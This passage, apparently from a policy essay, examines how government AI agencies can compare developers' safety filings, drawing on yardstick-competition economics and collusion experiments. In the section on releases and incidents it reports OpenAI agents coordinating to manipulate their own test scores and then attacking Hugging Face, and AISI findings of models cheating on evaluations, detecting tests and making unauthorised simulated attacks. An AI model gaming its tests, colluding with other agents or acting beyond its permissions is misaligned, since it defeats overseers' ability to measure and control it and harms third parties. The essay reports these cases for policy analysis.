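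The drop from 2 to 1.4 shows how much comparison can matter. A government that had seen only Anthropic's figures might have planned for progress twice as fast as before, while data from the wider field suggested an increase of about 40%. METR did not need every developer's private files to notice this. Its estimate also relied partly on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

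Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. An agency that received such evidence from every developer would know things that public forecasters do not. It might still struggle to predict what the industry will do, because METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

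The published part was enough to make some forecasters reconsider their timelines, including the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). They still disagreed: the researcher Paul Christiano saw a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and there were many sceptics. These forecasters were also reacting to the same report about one company, so if METR was wrong, many of them will be wrong too.

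Developers publish some of this information for their own reasons. Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

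AISI made its most prominent forecast on 29 November, in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that the institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Much of the evidence that ai-monitor reports from the letter was already public, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's figure that AI was leading 26% of its research and development. AISI added results from its own tests. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

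Burnham used the forecast to argue for an international agreement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G-20 countries to agree on a compact when Britain chairs the group in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. No public account of those calls mentions either company's test results. Publishing the letter let the government use its argument with everyone, but also let the developers read it.

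AISI evidently wants better evidence. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, discusses what information would help governments and the public follow the use of AI to build AI. The primer also warns that progress could slow as well as speed up.

### Releases and incidents

An agency that receives a model for testing knows that a release is probably near. The European Commission may learn even earlier, because developers have to tell it when a training run passes the computing threshold. Competitors usually get neither notice. But the developer decides when to launch, and it knows its budget, product plans and progress on its next model, none of which the agency can learn from the developer's rivals.

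Suppose there are five developers, their launch dates have a correlation of 0.6, and officials' guess at any one date is typically off by six months. If officials learned the exact dates of four developers, their error about the fifth would fall to about 4.2 months, but the fifth would still know its own plan far better than they do. The agency can predict the industry as a whole better than any one developer can, but in a negotiation it usually has to predict the developer it is negotiating with.

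Governments can also make a release date more predictable by controlling it. In June 2026 US officials knew that OpenAI would not launch GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, because they had asked it not to. They knew this through their authority over the company, and they would not have learned more from a competitor's filing.

Incidents are a better case for pooling because they are rare. Suppose each of five developers has a serious incident once every two years on average, and the incidents are unrelated. A single developer has a 61% chance of seeing none in a given year, so it can learn little about its own risk from a clean record. An agency that receives reports from all five has only an 8% chance of seeing none, and will see 2.5 a year on average. The agency can therefore estimate the industry's rate much sooner, which would help an official decide how much monitoring to demand in a contract.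 It still would not know which company will have the next incident.

To predict what the industry will do from its safety filings, an agency needs developers to notice incidents and report them promptly. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own test scores, according to ai-monitor. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company gave its first public account at the end of July. If so, an agency that depended on OpenAI's reports could have learned of the problem months late.

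Britain's rules on incidents worried Parliament as well. In September 2026, the chair of the science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like this one (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting and legal powers to access models among the gaps in British policy.

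Behavioural tests may give earlier warning than incident reports. AISI said in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A buyer could reasonably ask OpenAI for tighter limits on what the model can access. AISI published both findings, so a bank could make the same request.

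### Positions on policy

Safety filings are a poor guide to what companies will say about a proposed law, because developers write them to describe models and risks. Better evidence is usually public. Companies that lobby the US Congress must file quarterly reports listing the issues they worked on and how much they spent. They don't have to state which side they took in these reports, but they often do in letters, testimony and consultation responses. Meta publicly explained why it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The Straits Times has also reported on a plan by Anthropic's chief executive for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

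Filings could still help officials judge how strongly a company is likely to resist a proposed rule. Suppose a government proposes that developers report incidents within 72 hours, and one company says this is impossible. If its past reports arrived within two days of each incident, officials can expect it to give way. If those reports took three weeks, the objection is probably sincere, and the government may have to offer a longer deadline or help with the cost.

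Developers also try to predict what governments will do, and they can hire people who know how officials think. The Commons letter raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding body. The committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA held.

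In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials did not need safety filings to predict what the companies would do. Anthropic's two exceptions were already in its terms for military use, and officials could judge OpenAI's and Google's positions from their own talks with those companies.

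## How developers can weaken the agency's advantage

A developer that knows officials are comparing it with its rivals can change what they see. It can make its reports match its rivals' reports, hide how well it could do, exchange information with its rivals directly, or stop cooperating. The agency can respond to each tactic, but most responses require money or legal powers.

### Telling the same story

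The payment scheme that compares two developers' reported costs fails if both always report 70, because each then receives 80. Neither gains by truthfully reporting a cost of 40, because it would then receive only 40. When both report 70, the government is 40 better off per developer, which is less than the 50 it would have gained by offering everyone 70 without comparing reports.

AI developers would probably find it easier to align their claims about feasibility than their cost figures. If they all call a safeguard infeasible, officials can't point to a rival as a counterexample.

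*Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) models firms that agree on a joint strategy before any of them knows its own costs and cannot communicate afterwards. In this model, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying one another. AI developers have more ways to make such commitments than water companies do, since some already buy computing from one another or own shares in one another. There is no sign that anyone has used such a deal to influence a safety filing.

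A regulator can design a scheme that leaves firms no reason to collude, but only by accepting more inefficiency from the less productive ones. Tangerås also found that comparison stops being useful as firms' private information becomes almost perfectly correlated, which is when it ought to work best. Laffont and Martimort had found instead that the cost of collusion disappears in that case. According to *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006), the models differ in what firms know when they agree to collude. Laffont and Martimort's firms already know their own costs, so the regulator can exploit the conflicts of interest among them.

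### What happened in the laboratory

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested how easily firms collude when a regulator compares them. Students played in pairs for 50 rounds, each running a local monopoly and choosing its unit cost. The rules rewarded some slack, as if managers preferred an easier job. In some pairs, each firm could charge no more than the other firm's cost, as in Shleifer's scheme. In the others, neither firm could charge more than the average of their two costs.

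In theory, Shleifer's rule is better for the public. Firms that compete under it choose a cost of 4, the social optimum, and each earns 144 points a round. Under the average rule, they choose a cost of about 13 and each earns 353. But if both firms choose a cost of 20, each earns 400 under either rule, so they gain far more by colluding under Shleifer's rule.

Under Shleifer's rule, almost 60% of the students' choices were exactly 20, compared with about 25% under the average rule. Nearly 40% of the pairs under Shleifer's rule colluded perfectly in more than 40 of the 50 rounds. Total welfare was 76% of the maximum, compared with 88% under the average rule, which was supposed to be worse. The students reached these results by reacting to each other's costs. A student whose cost had been lower than the other's usually raised it in the next round.

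In *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015) let participants chat before each round, which is closer to how real firms behave. They compared four rules in an industry of two firms, one twice as large as the other. The price under full collusion was always 12.

| Each firm's price is set at | Predicted price without collusion | Actual average price | Rounds with full collusion |
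|---|---|---|---|
| The average cost of all firms, weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
| The simple average cost of all firms | 6 | 10.99 | 71% |
| The average cost of the other firms (Shleifer's rule) | 1 | 9.80 | 56% |
| The lowest cost of any firm | 12 | 11.65 | 92% |

Shleifer's rule produced the lowest prices this time, but the average price was still much closer to the collusive price of 12 than to the predicted 1. Holding every firm to the best performer worked worst. Under that rule, a firm that cuts its cost below everyone else's also lowers its own price, so no firm wants to have the lowest cost. An agency that always demanded the strongest safeguard any developer had built could create the same problem, although AI developers also have customers who may pay for safer products.

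Dijkstra and colleagues then tested the size-weighted average and Shleifer's rule on industries of two or three firms. Firms of equal size colluded fully in about two-thirds of rounds under either rule, compared with about 44% for firms of unequal size. This is encouraging for agencies because AI developers differ greatly in size. There are also more than three of them, and Dijkstra and colleagues note that groups of more than two find it hard to collude in experiments unless they can talk. But AI companies do talk to each other, and nobody has run this experiment with firms compared on their safeguards instead of their costs.

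### Paying someone to break ranks

Chong and Huet suggest rewarding a firm that tells the truth when another lies. In a single round, this works if the reward is larger than the gain from lying together but too small to tempt a high-cost firm to pose as a low-cost one. In a long relationship, the reward must be much larger. If a joint lie earns each firm 30 a year and could last ten years, a firm that ends it gives up 300, so a one-off reward must exceed that. Chong and Huet accept that such a large reward may be unrealistic.

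They also consider making firms bid for a market before the regulator starts comparing the firms. If the winner keeps the market for long enough, each firm is tempted to bid for its rival's territory, so firms find it harder to trust each other. Bidding can instead help very impatient firms collude. Developers already compete for federal users through OneGov, and a company that had agreed with its rivals to call a safeguard unaffordable might abandon the agreement to win a large contract.

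An agency that runs its own tests has a simpler defence against developers agreeing on what to report. It is harder for them to agree on their scores in a test that AISI designs and runs, because they would have to hand over weaker models to influence the results.

### Holding back

The ratchet effect, in which good results bring tougher terms later, gives a developer a reason to hide how well it can do. If a developer catches a misbehaving model within an hour, its next agreement may require it to do so every time, so reporting that detection takes a day would be safer. After an official said in June that any model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos would have to go through the administration, other developers also had a reason to show testers slightly weaker results.

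The ratchet effect is hard to remove when the government deals with only one developer. Suppose the government buys a safeguard each year for three years from a developer whose cost is either 40 or 70. A low-cost developer that poses as a high-cost one earns 30 a year, or 90 in all. If it reveals its true cost in the first year, the government will pay it only 40 in later years, so to get the truth the government must pay 130 in the first year, which covers the cost of 40 and the forgone 90. But a high-cost developer can then "take the money and run", as economists call it, by claiming to have low costs, collecting the 130 for a profit of 60, and refusing to supply anything afterwards.

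The government can solve the problem by comparing the developer with a second one whose costs are related. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche showed that this works for a relationship of any length and any correlation other than zero. The developer faces the comparison only once, because after the first year the government knows its cost and simply reimburses it. They point out that this would fit regulators' practice, since contracts based on such comparisons, called yardstick contracts, are rare and cost reimbursement is common. A regulator with only one firm can get the same result if a competitor with related costs might enter later, but it then needs a long-term contract.

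CAISI and AISI cannot impose the large penalties this requires, so they still face the ratchet effect. They can retest a model once it is on sale and compare its abilities with those of the version they saw earlier. This would expose a developer that had held back, but only after the launch.

### Why an agency might prefer not to know

A firm may also decide not to invest in becoming more efficient if it expects the regulator to take away the gains. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) shows that comparing firms may discourage such investment, and that it can be best to limit what the regulator knows.

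For example, a developer can spend 10 on research that has a 50% chance of cutting the cost of a safeguard from 70 to 40. The safeguard is worth 120 to the government, so if officials can't tell whether the research succeeded, their best offer is 70, and a developer that succeeds keeps 30. If they can tell that it succeeded, they offer 40, and the developer earns nothing from the research it paid for.

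| How often officials learn the true cost | Does the developer do the research? | Developer's average profit | Government's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | 5 | 50 |
| One time in four | Yes | 1.25 | 53.75 |
| Always | No | 0 | 50 |

If the government always learns the developer's true cost, the developer has no reason to do the research that could lower it, so the government gains no more than if it never learned the cost. The government does best when it learns the cost as often as it can while still leaving the research worthwhile for the developer.

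Sobel also finds that comparison doesn't help a regulator that can pay firms at no cost to society and does not care who ends up with the money. Few governments are in that position. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche explain that the damage to investment arises when the regulator cannot commit to its terms before firms invest. British utility regulators deal with this by fixing terms, typically for no more than five to seven years, so that a firm can keep some of what it saves. An AI agency could make a similar commitment, but even two years would cover several generations of models, and officials might badly regret the commitment.

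One reason to think that comparing developers' filings would do less harm to investment in AI safeguards is that a developer with an unusually good safeguard may want officials to notice it and require the same of everyone. Its rivals would then have to spend money that it has already spent. The harm comes when officials instead ask more of the leader alone.

### Talking to each other

The agency's advantage also shrinks if developers tell one another what they tell the agency. They can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Felstead notes that its 2025 information-sharing agreement is voluntary and that very few details about how it works are public. The Forum includes Amazon and Meta, which have no testing agreement with CAISI, but not xAI, which has one. The Forum could therefore have a wider view than the agency on some subjects.

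OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by testing each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Anthropic reported that one of them, the reasoning model o3, was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse. An agency would have gained no advantage by telling Anthropic that its models trailed o3, because Anthropic already knew. The companies tested only models that were already on sale, though, so an agency testing unreleased ones would still have had an advantage.

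A more recent case involved unreleased models. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, says that the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

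If the companies had not yet spoken to each other when they made those reports, only the government knew that two laboratories had made similar discoveries independently. This would have been valuable to know, because a weakness that two teams find within months of each other is probably within reach of a third, perhaps in another country. The companies are not publishing exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government's advantage lasted, but it had ended by the time the companies wrote their joint statement. The companies did not disclose in it whether they had shared their methods. If they had not, US officials may still be the only people who can compare the two discoveries in detail.

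The episode is a rare public example of officials holding comparable confidential information from two developers at once. The officials used it to plan a warning, and there is no public evidence that they asked either company for better terms on anything else.

### How far antitrust law keeps them apart

Developers that coordinate more closely could face antitrust claims. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit claims the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

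AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller doubts that companies need an exemption for much of what they want to do, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

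If Miller is right, antitrust law protects the agency's advantage less than it might seem to. Developers can most safely share information with each other about vulnerabilities, incidents and dangerous capabilities, which is also what safety filings contain. The law is strictest about prices, bids and plans to limit output. Safety filings contain no prices, though a testing schedule may reveal a launch date. So the agency's most secure advantage is probably its knowledge of when each developer plans to release a model and how far along it is.

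### Depending on the companies

An agency that compares developers depends on them for most of the information it compares. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argue in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) that the firms a government regulates are often its best source on the risks of their products, the cost of reducing those risks, and which technologies are feasible. Firms gladly share information that makes them look good, but regulators also need the information that doesn't, and they usually cannot pay for it.

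Firms that want to keep information from the government face a collective action problem. A working-paper version, *Securing Truth for Power*, explains that a firm cannot take back information it has disclosed, and that the government can use it to regulate the whole sector. Firms are therefore better off if they all keep quiet, but one firm may still gain by talking.

Rivalry between firms can give a developer a reason to share information with the agency. If a new rule would cost most developers five times as much as one that already complies, that developer may discreetly give officials the evidence they need to write the rule, because it would gain whatever business its rivals lose. Coglianese and colleagues expect other firms to punish a "squealer", so they think regulators do best to gather such information informally and out of public view. They even argue that a close relationship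 with an individual firm, which critics might call regulatory capture, can serve the public if it yields information that leads to better rules.

Amazon's warning about Fable, passed on by telephone, shows how quickly such information can reach the top of government. It also shows the risk, because the source had its own commercial interests. Coglianese and colleagues accept that openness protects the public from abuse, and they want the law to balance it against the need for private conversations. CAISI's informal reports to the White House provide the privacy that Coglianese and colleagues recommend, but little of the openness.

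Officials in Washington depend on developers for monitoring as well as access. Duball describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation that relies on independent audits and the companies' own internal controls. Officials who rely on a developer to monitor its own models will find it hard to dispute the results.

### Leaving, or going to another government

A developer that dislikes how an agency uses its filings can write less in them or, where the arrangement is voluntary, stop sending them. This limits what the agency can ask for. Suppose testing is worth 15 to a developer, because it gets expert help and can tell customers that the government has examined its model, and costs 5 in staff time. The agency can then demand concessions worth up to 10 before the developer would be better off leaving.

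When a developer leaves, the agency loses a disproportionate share of its comparisons. With five developers, it can compare ten pairs of companies, but if one leaves, only six pairs remain. A developer that knows this can ask for better treatment simply because its departure would weaken the agency's comparisons, particularly if it has the best model.

Developers can also favour one government over another. A company that wants help with export rules in Washington has good reason to give US officials the earliest access, and September's request to keep new models from AISI showed how easily a government can encourage this. If governments tested models jointly and shared the results, as Britain and the United States did with the Chinese model Kimi K3, no developer could reward one government by shutting the other out. But a government that values exclusive knowledge will not want to share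 it.

Legal duties are the more reliable way to keep developers reporting. A developer cannot stop reporting to the European Commission and still lawfully sell a covered model in Europe. It could keep the model off the European market, but it would lose far more business that way than by refusing voluntary testing. The Commission can therefore press developers harder than AISI can, even if AISI's testers understand the models better.

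### The burden of knowing

Information about a danger can also limit what an agency is free to do, so the most alarming filings are some of the least useful for bargaining. Once a developer has reported a serious problem, officials who do nothing share the blame if it causes harm. They cannot easily save the report for a negotiation either, because an official who offered to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in exchange for a discount would risk a scandal, and perhaps lives.

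The cryptography discoveries meant that officials had to get banks, companies and government departments to replace vulnerable systems without helping attackers find the weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for this work to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, in a separate statement with two other government bodies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

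According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the two messages were compatible, but even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By the end of the week, a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

The administration needed help from Anthropic and OpenAI to calm the public, and it circulated their joint statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Officials therefore had little reason to start a dispute with either company that week. The companies could also say that they had reported the weaknesses promptly.
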